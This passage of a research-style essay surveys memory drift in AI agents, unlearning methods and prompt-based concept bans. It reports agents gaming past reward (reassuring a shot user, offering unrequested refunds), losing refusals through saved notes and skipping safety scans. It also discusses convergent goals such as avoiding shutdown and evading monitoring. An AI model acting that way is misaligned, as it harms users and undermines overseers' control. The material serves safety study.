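Notes that persist between sessions give drift more time to develop, and they may contain nothing that looks like a bad goal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save summaries of the strategies that worked. When asked to write harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from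 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights never changed, so deleting the notes would return the agent to its original state. Deleting only the harmful notes would be harder, because the agent wrote them while solving software problems.

In another experiment, the notes did give agents something like a new goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. For example, a service agent whose records link refunds to good ratings may start to offer refunds that nobody requested. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had scored well before over actions that served the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

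In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that control agents with no memory were significantly safer than agents with misleading memories. The test has 108 questions on topics such as health and finance and 83 tool-use tasks. Each comes with a mixture of sound and misleading memories, and most of the misleading ones are nearly accurate but leave out a warning. The agent faces three related situations in a row, and its answers go into its memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about safe but burdensome answers. On the tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate rose from 73.5% in the first round to 94.0% in the third with this feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it.

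Repairing the records worked much better for facts than for work habits. On the questions, Qwen3-235B failed 76.9% of the time in the first round. Safety instructions reduced this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20.4%. On the tool tasks, the same measures reduced the rate only from 77.1% to 74.7% and then 69.5%. Many of these failures come from false beliefs, such as overconfidence in coffee as a headache cure, rather than unwanted goals. But an agent that acts on a stored belief about what has worked before can pursue something its operator never asked for.

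Herd had this kind of change in mind when he argued that memory can alter what an agent in effect pursues. He adds that it would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful ones. An agent that can remember where to file a report could also remember that hiding an action avoids trouble. Wiping everything would solve this, but the agent would no longer learn from experience. Herd compares an agent without lasting memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the common errors or the exceptions. He expects companies to pay for agents that do learn, so a full wipe will be least attractive in the long, complicated jobs where drift has the most time to develop.

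Repeated summarising makes selective deletion harder still. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a stored preference can become stronger or weaker each time an agent condenses its notes, and defines goal drift as a shift away from the original instructions caused by biases that accumulate in memory. Because the biases accumulate, no single entry may be responsible for the drift. The paper proposes measuring the distance between an agent's current memory and a reference record of the truth. Operators who keep such a record can restore the memory to an earlier state instead of searching for the entry that caused the drift.

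Claims about how far an agent's conclusions about its own goals would change its behaviour still rest mostly on argument. Herd mentions reports of chatbots that claim to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people attribute this behaviour to ChatGPT's memory feature, but Herd did not try to reproduce it. In a follow-up essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, he imagines an agent that finishes a subtask, asks what it was for, and keeps asking until it questions why it follows its user's goals. For this to matter in the long run, the agent only needs enough memory for its answer to affect later sessions. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that tested this directly.

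### What comes back in the next session

Deleting the coding agent's notes would restore its refusals because the tendency to refuse is in its weights. An unwanted tendency in the weights would also come back. If training has made a model too eager to please, it will still be too eager to please after the operator deletes its records. The experiments on goal drift do not test this, because Arike and colleagues gave their agents goals only through prompts and left goals acquired in training to later work.

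Drift can also start again if its cause is outside the agent. In the first trading test, the agents began with no history and no shares, and the emails and news were enough to make them drift. A nightly wipe would have returned them to that starting point, and new emails would have arrived in the morning. The researchers found that the most effective messages appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful, harmless or honest. Developers had trained that wish into the agent, so wiping its records would not remove it.

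An agent can also work out a useful subgoal afresh in every session. Take the warehouse agent from the previous section, which can raise its score by skipping safety scans, and suppose that it has a probability p of discovering this in any one session. If the operator wipes its notes after every session, it will skip scans in about np sessions out of n. If it keeps its notes and always uses what it has found, it will skip scans in session t with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, because it needs to have made the discovery only once by then. Over 100 sessions, the expected numbers are:

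| Chance of discovery per session | Sessions with skipped scans, notes wiped | Sessions with skipped scans, notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 57 |
| 20% | 20 | 96 |
| 90% | 90 | nearly 100 |

The wipe helps a great deal when the shortcut is hard to find, though even at 2% the agent has an 87% chance of finding it at least once. It barely helps when the shortcut is easy to find. A more capable agent will usually find things more easily, so the same deletion policy will protect the operator less after an upgrade.

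The argument does not require the agent to have the same goal each time. Some subgoals are useful for almost any purpose. More money or computing power would help an agent run a warehouse, trade shares or prove theorems, and it can do none of these if someone switches it off. Writers on AI risk call such subgoals *convergent instrumental goals*. An operator could give a system a new goal every morning and erase everything every night, and the system might still try to gain resources and avoid interruption every day. The risk would be much the same as if the system had kept its memories and a single goal.

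Whether the risk is the same depends on how well the operator controls what the agent pursues in each session. If a prompt can reliably set the goal, it can also set limits that take priority over the goal, such as never doing anything the agent's developers would object to if they fully understood the purpose and the consequences. The agent might still realise that more computing power would be useful, but it would not take any without permission. More capable models may also understand such limits better.

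The evidence is mixed on whether models respect that kind of priority. Menon and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system prompt, which is where operators put their instructions, and then a contradictory goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. These models date from 2025, and the experiment tested conflicts between two goals, not between a goal and a limit. If limits of this kind do hold, they would keep the agent safe whether or not anyone deleted its records.

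### Comparison with human amnesia

People with severe amnesia can keep feeling an emotion after they forget what caused it. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied patients with damage on both sides of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms lasting memories. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, five patients and five healthy people watched sad or funny film clips, took a memory test five to ten minutes later, and rated their feelings several times over the next half-hour or so. The healthy participants remembered about six to eight times as many details as the patients, but all five patients continued to feel the emotion. One woman who could not recall a single detail of the sad clips stayed sad for well over half an hour.

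The sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the comparison group. Feinstein suggested that people find it harder to deal with a feeling when they don't know its cause. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, thought the data were strong but said the researchers could have tested this explanation by telling the patients why they were sad. The sample of five patients is very small, though Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains* reports a similar result in Alzheimer's disease. In that study, all four patients who remembered nothing of the sad films still felt sad after the memory test, and three still felt sad 30 minutes later.

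In a much older case, a patient's learned aversion outlasted her memory of what caused it. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that the psychologist Claparède shook hands with an amnesic patient while hiding a pin between his fingers. Some time later, she was reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the prick.

A wiped AI agent need not keep its moods or aversions as the patients did. The patients lost one kind of memory, but they kept a body and a brain that the experience had already changed. A model that starts a new session keeps only its weights, which the earlier session normally did not alter, so it has nothing in which sadness about a forgotten film could persist. In this respect, deletion is more thorough for a model than amnesia is for a person, but the model still keeps every disposition it had before the earlier session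 began.

Studies of eating give a closer parallel, because they concern a want that can return when a person forgets having satisfied it. In *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?* (1998), Rozin and colleagues describe two patients who remembered almost nothing from more than a minute earlier. On three occasions, the researchers offered each patient a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Both patients readily ate it every time, and they usually started on a third lunch offered after a similar interval. The researchers concluded that people stop eating partly because they remember having eaten.

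However, the patients may not have felt hungry. Stevenson and Boutelle (2024), in *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, describe Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient known as HM. Over six days he rated himself before and after meals on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full, and his ratings stayed around 50. He never complained of hunger when testing ran past mealtimes, yet he ate a second main meal almost immediately after the first, leaving only the salad. So amnesia may have removed a reason to refuse food without making him want it more. HM also had damage to the amygdala, which researchers first blamed for his eating. However, *Hippocampal-dependent appetitive control is impaired by experimental exposure to a Western-style diet* cites later animal studies in which damage to the hippocampus alone disrupted the ability to tell hunger from fullness.

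Higgs, Williamson and colleagues, in *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals*, found that amnesic patients lost some of their liking for a food they had just eaten, as other people do, even though they did not remember eating it. A reset model has no such trace of what it did. Although deleting an agent's record of a goal can remove that goal, deleting its record of what it has done can make it pursue a goal it has already achieved. For example, if an agent has a standing instruction to pay suppliers' invoices and someone deletes its payment log, it can't tell that it paid an invoice yesterday and is likely to pay it again unless the bank's records show the earlier payment.

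## Removing knowledge from a model's weights

Deleting an agent's records doesn't change its weights, which hold nearly everything a language model knows when a session starts. Unlearning methods are meant to remove some of that knowledge. Most research on them deals with private data, copyrighted text and hazardous facts, and hardly any deals with goals. Unlearning is still relevant to goals because an AI that doesn't know how to bring about an unwanted outcome is less likely to do so.

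### What counts as unlearned

Researchers call the examples a model should lose the *forget set* and those whose effects it should keep the *retain set*. As Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, explain, *exact unlearning* aims for the same weights that a model would have if developers had retrained it from scratch without the forget set. *Approximate unlearning* asks only that the two models give similar outputs. *SoK* writes the aim as

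p_u = argmin D(p, p\*), over all p that the method can produce

Here p\* is the set of probabilities the retrained model would assign to possible outputs, p_u is the same set for the unlearned model, and D measures how far apart the two sets are. For a large model, nobody knows p\*, because finding it would require the retraining that developers want to avoid.

Developers can reduce the retraining that exact unlearning requires if they prepare for it before training the model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a scheme in which developers divide the training data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and combine the sub-models. When someone asks for a deletion, the developers retrain only the sub-models that were trained on that data. If there are 20 equal shards and the request affects one, they repeat about a twentieth of the work. The scheme gave large speed-ups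 for image classifiers, but Lizzo and Heck think it is rarely practical for large language models. It needs a special training set-up and far more storage, and it can't help with a model that already exists. A fact that appears all over the web would also be in every shard, so deleting it would mean retraining every sub-model.

### Three ways to do it

Most methods run part of the ordinary training procedure in reverse. In training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on that prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The *gradient* shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training adjusts the weights so that the loss falls. *Gradient ascent* adjusts them so that the loss on the forget set rises, which makes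 the unwanted text less and less likely.

On its own this soon damages the rest of the model, because the same weights also support other text. Methods therefore usually add a second term:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

The developers look for the weights θ that minimise L. The first term rewards bad predictions on the forget set, the second rewards good predictions on the retain set, and λ sets how much the second counts. Because −log p has no upper limit, training can always lower L by making the forget set less likely, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model. A variant called negative preference optimisation slows this down. According to *SoK*, its inventors proved that it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Other variants drop the reversed loss and instead train the model to say "I don't know", to give wrong answers, or to spread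 its probability evenly over all tokens.

A different family scrambles the activations. In *representation misdirection*, developers choose a layer and a random vector u, and train the model to minimise

L(θ) = ‖h(x_f) − u‖² + λ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h(x_f) and h(x_r) are the layer's activations on a forget example and a retain example, and h₀ is what the original model computed. On the forbidden subject the later layers receive something close to noise, while on everything else they receive roughly what they did before. *Circuit breaking* is similar, but pushes the activations on forget examples at right angles to the original ones. (Linear concept erasure also acts on activations, but removes a single concept from them.) *SoK* classes representation misdirection as suppression, not removal.

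The last approach is to filter the unwanted documents out of the training data and train a new model on what is left, rather than make an existing model forget them. This gives the cleanest result, but developers who have already finished a model have to start again.

### The relearning test

A relearning test checks whether knowledge returns after a little further training. If that training includes the test answers and the model then gets them right, researchers can't tell whether it remembered them or learned them from the new training.

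Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got round this by using facts that don't help anyone guess one another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method has really removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct. Formally,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

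They divided each collection of facts into five parts of 157 questions, used unlearning on all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the four parts contain no clues to the fifth, any improvement there should come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They summarised the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on it after the same retraining

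The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, representation misdirection and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger still recovered the dates after strengthening representation misdirection until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, about what guessing gives on four-choice questions.

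The result was different for one collection, which paired random names with random birth years that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on it. That is close to what we would expect from a model that had never seen the pairs, since such a model reached at most 31% accuracy by guessing. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, explains that an earlier version of this collection contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and that the unlearned facts had seemed recoverable until he and Deeb corrected the mistake. He concludes that facts added by a short round of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove, so studies that rely on them may overstate how well unlearning works.

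Other researchers doubt the evidence that unlearning is shallow. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Deeb and Roger's test, which used held-out facts, but it may apply to simpler relearning tests. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that only 40–47% of the answers recovered in its tests appeared genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or were degenerate text, so a multiple-choice score can overstate how much knowledge has returned.

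A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model. Roger also worries about methods that make a model hard to fine-tune. A model might fail to produce a fact on nearly every prompt but produce it when the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning couldn't remove that block, the model would wrongly pass the test. Roger writes that all the methods of this kind he knows of so far fail against well-chosen fine-tuning.

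### Traces that remain inside

Relearning changes the model under examination. Two studies from 2026 looked for traces without retraining it.

*Suppression or Deletion* tested 12 methods on an image classifier. The researchers made it forget one category, such as birds, and then tried to restore it. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, to find features specific to birds. Then they adjusted each of those features in the unlearned model:

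ĥ = h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl)

Here h_unl and h_orig are the feature's values in the unlearned and original models. Setting α = 1 copies the original value, but the researchers used α = 10, which goes well past it. Most of the methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to zero or nearly zero. After the adjustment, a model that had learned random labels for birds recognised 100% of birds. Even a model retrained without any birds went from 0% to as much as 99.6%.

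The retrained model probably never lacked the features of birds, because its retraining began from a network that had already learned from a much larger set of images, which makes that last number less alarming. The test also supplies part of what it is meant to detect, because it feeds in values from a model that still recognises birds. A high score therefore shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still use such features, but not that the model would produce them unaided. Only one unlearning method scored 0% at every layer tested, and it resets layers and trains them again. Those layers may be unable to use the features that the test feeds in.

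Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained two language models to memorise the records, applied five unlearning methods to a few of them, and audited the results with full access to the models' output probabilities. After one form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the chosen postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting, but the audit recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes. Training a model to say that it doesn't know did little better, as the average error on years of birth, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.03 under audit.

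As a control, Hu and colleagues trained a model on everything except the chosen records, and the audit recovered no more from it than chance would. This suggests that gradient ascent leaves a trace because it trains the model to avoid the right postcode, and so to treat it differently from all the wrong ones, which a model that had never seen the postcode would not do. Negative preference optimisation resisted the audit better, though a wider search still came closer to the truth than random guesses did.

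The postcode test covered only five people, so the exact percentage matters less than the contrast with the control. It matters more that the model learned the records through fine-tuning, because Deeb and Roger found that kind of knowledge easiest to remove. Whether information survives evidently depends on the removal method and on how thoroughly the auditor searches for it.

### Rebuilding the network

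If unlearning leaves knowledge behind because it changes the weights too little, larger changes should work better. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning partly predicts its resistance to relearning.

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that a model can retain knowledge its outputs no longer show. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. Its outputs suggested that it had unlearned Korean, but when the researchers resumed training in Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They repeated the copying with a student network that started from random weights. This network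 also behaved like the oracle, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*. In practice no oracle is available, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method and then distilled the result into a new network. The student learned the behaviour it saw, and the ability that the teacher was hiding mostly stayed behind. To save computing power, they also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

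θ_new = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which discards the old weights. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α slows relearning, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining takes and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

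Those results come from models built for the experiment. On Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained model, the same approach made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88% on average, and other methods matched that trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data to repair the model. In a test on arithmetic, distillation helped less when the first step, meant to remove only multiplication, had also damaged the teacher's addition. A student can also pick up a teacher's preferences from data that never mention them, so a method that removes skills may still pass on motives.

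Developers can also arrange a clean separation during training. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues control which weights each training example may change. Examples on a chosen subject update only a designated part of the network, which the developers later remove. Lizzo and Heck describe a related method that takes less computation and works on finished models. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted task, then subtract the difference between the new and old weights, called a task vector, from the original weights. This can be done after developers find out what the model has learned, whereas routing has to begin before anyone knows. But subtraction relies on the unwanted skill lying along a direction in the weights that other skills don't share.

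### Keeping the knowledge out

The strongest result so far comes from models that never learned the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with and some without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, and those it classified as harmless were restored. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

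The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier methods usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Lee and colleagues had called accurate filtering impractical at the scale of modern training data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed little compute, which weakens that claim, at least for a subject with its own vocabulary, such as virology. A goal such as gaining influence over people has no distinct vocabulary, and documents that could teach it include most novels and a good deal of historical writing. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only modest models, trained just until the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice test of hazardous biology. Larger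 models may be better at working out what the filter removed. Roger similarly argues that a developer has to get the filter right before an expensive training run, because experiments on small models may not show what a large one can guess.

### What else goes missing

Developers who can't retrain from scratch have to choose a forget set, which is difficult even when they know exactly which words they want removed. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing songs and books. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing exactly the next 100. Each request named 50 works, which the model was supposed to stop reproducing. It was still supposed to be able to reproduce other works and answer questions about all the works.

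The text of a song is usually spread across many documents. Jha and colleagues found pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one set of training data. Copies and quotations turned up even in a Python file and a restaurant review. One new song overlapped with older text because it quotes a poem from 1910. When the researchers built forget sets by searching for matching text, a standard unlearning method made only about 21% of the requested passages unextractable, and it did slightly more damage to works that nobody had asked to have removed.

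Next they gave the method the exact passages they would later test. Extraction of the requested works fell by 99.4% on average across six models, but extraction of other works also fell, by 86.3%. Scores on six tests of general ability dropped by 5.5 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.9 to 10.4 across models.

The unlearning method also mattered. The table shows averages for three of the smaller models. SimNPO is a simplified variant of negative preference optimisation, and UNDIAL trains a model to match an edited version of its own predictions.

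| Forget set | Method | Requested works: fall in extraction | Other works: fall in extraction | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Exact passages | Representation misdirection | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |
| Results of a text search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Results of a text search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
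| Results of a text search | Representation misdirection | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |

When the forget set contained the exact passages, UNDIAL removed every requested passage without measurably reducing general ability, so unlearning doesn't have to cause that kind of damage. But every combination that suppressed the chosen songs also strongly suppressed other songs. That may be tolerable for copyright. It would matter more to someone who wanted a model to lose one plan but keep similar ones, and a plan has no official text to copy into the forget set.

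### Limits that perfect erasure would not remove

Even exact unlearning, which would leave a model identical to one that had never seen the data, could not stop the knowledge from coming back through the model's input. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Language models can use new information from a prompt, so a model that has lost a fact can act on it again as soon as someone supplies it. The researchers conclude that developers would still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

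O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this with their filtered models, which had no hazardous biology in their weights but could use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Circuit breaking offered some protection because it interferes with the processing of a subject wherever the information comes from. It fails under further training, which filtering resists, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. An agent with a web browser regularly reads new documents, and one of them could contain the removed knowledge even if nobody is attacking the agent.

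The model may also be able to work out the missing fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on documents that gave only the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could then identify the coded city as Paris and answer other questions about it using what they already knew about Paris. They did this without worked examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning first.

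The hints are enough to identify the city because each distance narrows down where it can be. If one document gives its distance from New York as about 5,800 km, the city could be anywhere on a circle that passes through Paris. A distance of about 9,700 km from Tokyo gives a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points. A third distance normally determines which of them is the city. Each document is harmless alone, so a filter that checks documents one at a time would let all of them through. The model must have combined them during training, because none of them were in its context when it answered.

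The same study found that models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated. The city experiment was also easier because the documents supplied many consistent hints about a single target, and the model already had detailed knowledge of Paris, so it had only to recognise the city. Rediscovering a laboratory technique that its training documents never described would be much harder.

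How long an erasure lasts therefore depends on what kind of knowledge it removed. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another's, whereas knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack is closely connected to ordinary knowledge of computer security. Deeb and Roger had to restrict their test to isolated facts, which a model could not recover after perfect erasure unless someone supplied them again. Roger thinks some specialised knowledge would also be very hard for an AI to rediscover. He thinks it could probably reconstruct other knowledge given enough time to think, and in those cases he would rely on people monitoring its written reasoning. He expects the range of knowledge that developers can usefully remove to shrink as AI systems become more capable, and doesn't think the approach would work against a radically superintelligent one.

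### Losing the means and keeping the goal

Roger argues that removing information would make a takeover harder for badly misaligned AI systems "even if they tried", so his case doesn't depend on changing what an AI wants. For example, if developers removed what a model knows about the systems that monitor it, a model that wanted to escape monitoring would find it harder to do so, but would still have the same reason for wanting to. Roger also considers this kind of protection relatively easy to check, because developers can test whether a model knows certain facts but have no comparable test for what it would do with them.

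Erasing a fact could remove a goal that depended on it, as with the agent that began to help other AI systems because it believed they were people. More often, the fact is only a means to the goal. If the warehouse agent lost everything its weights contained about safety scanners, it would still be scored on parcels per hour, and it could find the shortcut again in its own log.

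## Instructions not to think about something

Few operators can remove an idea from a model's weights, but anyone who writes a prompt can tell the model to avoid it, as OpenAI did when it instructed a model not to mention goblins. This takes one sentence, though the sentence usually has to name what it forbids. Psychologists have studied the same difficulty in people since the 1980s, and researchers who test language models have borrowed the psychologists' questions and much of their vocabulary.

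### White bears

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to sit alone and say aloud whatever came into their heads. Half of the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they did, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

Students who first tried to suppress the thought of the bear still reported it about six times in five minutes. When they were then asked to think of the bear, they reported it about 22 times, compared with about 16 for students who had been asked to think of it from the start. Psychologists call this surplus a *rebound*. Reports after suppression also became more frequent over the five minutes, while those in every other condition became less frequent.

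In a second experiment, some students were told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. They later reported the bear 21 times on average, compared with 34 for students who had suppressed it without the Volkswagen and 15 for those who had started by thinking of it. The Volkswagen did not reliably reduce intrusions during suppression. Wegner and colleagues suggested that people looking for a distraction think about the light switch, the room and the experimenter, and faintly link each to the bear, so that these things later remind them of it. Someone with a single distraction would form fewer such links.

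Wegner later proposed *ironic process theory* to explain why a thought can intrude while a person is trying to avoid it. The theory describes two mental processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about, which keeps the mind busy while it works. The other is an automatic monitor that checks whether the forbidden thought has appeared, and it must hold some trace of that thought to recognise it. If the person also has to memorise a string of digits, the search works less well but the monitor carries on, so the thought should come up more often.

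Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested the theory by pooling 83 results from 31 studies. They expressed each result as

d = (average of the suppression group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d means that the people told to avoid the thought had it more often, or that it came to mind more easily. "Load" in the table means a second demand on attention, such as memorising digits.

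| When researchers measured the thought | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| Afterwards | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The comparison groups were told to concentrate on the thought. The large negative number therefore shows only that people who try to avoid a thought have it less than people who try to have it. It doesn't measure how they compare with people who never heard of the bear. The result under load supports the theory, but few studies tested it, and some of the difference may come from distracted people failing to concentrate. Most of the studies that found the effect used indirect measures such as reaction times, while the only one that didn't find it asked people to report their thoughts. The rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero once Wang and colleagues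 corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Telling someone not to think of a white bear therefore backfires less reliably than the experiment's fame suggests.

### Suppression with practice

Other research found that people can get better at keeping a thought out. In 2001, Michael Anderson and Collin Green had volunteers learn pairs of unrelated words, then showed them the first word of some pairs up to 16 times and asked them either to recall the second word or to keep it out of mind. On a later test, the volunteers remembered fewer of the words they had repeatedly kept out than of the words they had learned and then left alone. Later studies have generally found the same effect, though it is modest, and weaker in anxious or depressed people.

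Zulkayda Mamat and Anderson extended the method to real worries in 2023. Over three days they trained 120 adults in 16 countries to suppress thoughts about either feared or neutral events. The suppressed fears did not rebound. Participants remembered them less well and found them less vivid and upsetting, and an improvement in depression lasted three months.

These results can be reconciled with those of the white bear experiment. Wegner's students had no practice, and they had to keep checking for the thought so they could ring the bell. Anderson's volunteers were given a specific reminder and learned, over many attempts, to stop it from bringing back one memory. Wang and colleagues note that none of the experiments on load lasted more than ten minutes, and that Wegner himself expected searching for distractions to take less effort over time.

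Telling a language model in a prompt not to think about something is more like the unpractised attempt. The volunteers' brains changed as they practised, but the model starts every session with the same weights. Training it against a thought would be more like practice.

### Reading a banned concept from a model

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a ban removes a concept from a model's activations or only from its answers. Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote eight requests for each, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They added one of four instructions to each request, or none:

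- include the concept;
- do not mention the concept;
- do not mention or allude to something described in other words, such as a large white arctic mammal;
- do not mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

For each concept and each layer of the network, they trained a probe of the form

f(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the activations resemble those the model produces when it reads about the concept.

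A banned concept was still easy to read from the activations. When the researchers averaged the activations over all the words, the largest difference between a banned concept and an absent one was 0.63 (0.79 against 0.16; d = 2.11). When they used only the last word's activations, the largest difference was 0.28 (d = 0.72). For comparison, the effects in Wang and colleagues' table that favoured the white bear were 0.34 and 0.19.

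Most of this could be an unsurprising result of the prompt containing the words "white bear". In one version of the test, the researchers read the activations at the words that name the concept. At layer 0, before the network has done any processing, the score was already 0.80, whether the prompt asked for the concept or banned it. At the last layer, it was 0.85 for a ban and 0.87 for a request.

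The indirect ban partly addresses this objection because it never names the concept. The next table shows probe scores for three models, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Concept absent | Described and banned | Requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The order was the same in every model, and the difference between the banned and absent concepts was large, with d between 0.94 and 1.15. But a reader who sees "large white mammal living in arctic regions" also thinks of a polar bear, whatever the rest of the sentence says. The result shows that the models understood the description, but it can't show that banning the concept strengthened it, because no prompt mentioned the concept without asking for it or banning it.

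Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a banned concept was generally less readable than a requested one, so they don't claim a full white bear effect, which would require the reverse. There were exceptions in early layers, the largest at layer 3 on the last word of the prompt, where the banned concept scored 0.67 and the requested one 0.37. This may simply be because, in the sample prompts, the ban ends with the concept's name ("Do not mention white bear"), while the request ends with "in the description".

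The researchers also looked at *attention heads*, components that control how much each word draws on earlier words. On average, the heads gave slightly less weight to the concept's name under a ban than under a request, but some heads in the middle layers gave it more. The ban might work through those heads, which would make them a little like Wegner's monitor, but the researchers did not test what happens without them.

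### Does the concept leak into the text?

The same study measured whether banned concepts affected what Llama wrote. Llama mentioned the concept in 48.3% of outputs when asked to, in 10.0% when the prompt left the concept out, and in none under a ban. The last figure is zero partly because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the ban. Their comparison contains 375 outputs for the direct ban and 408 for the prompts without one. If all 33 missing outputs were violations, Llama broke the ban about 8% of the time, only slightly below the 10.0% rate without a ban.

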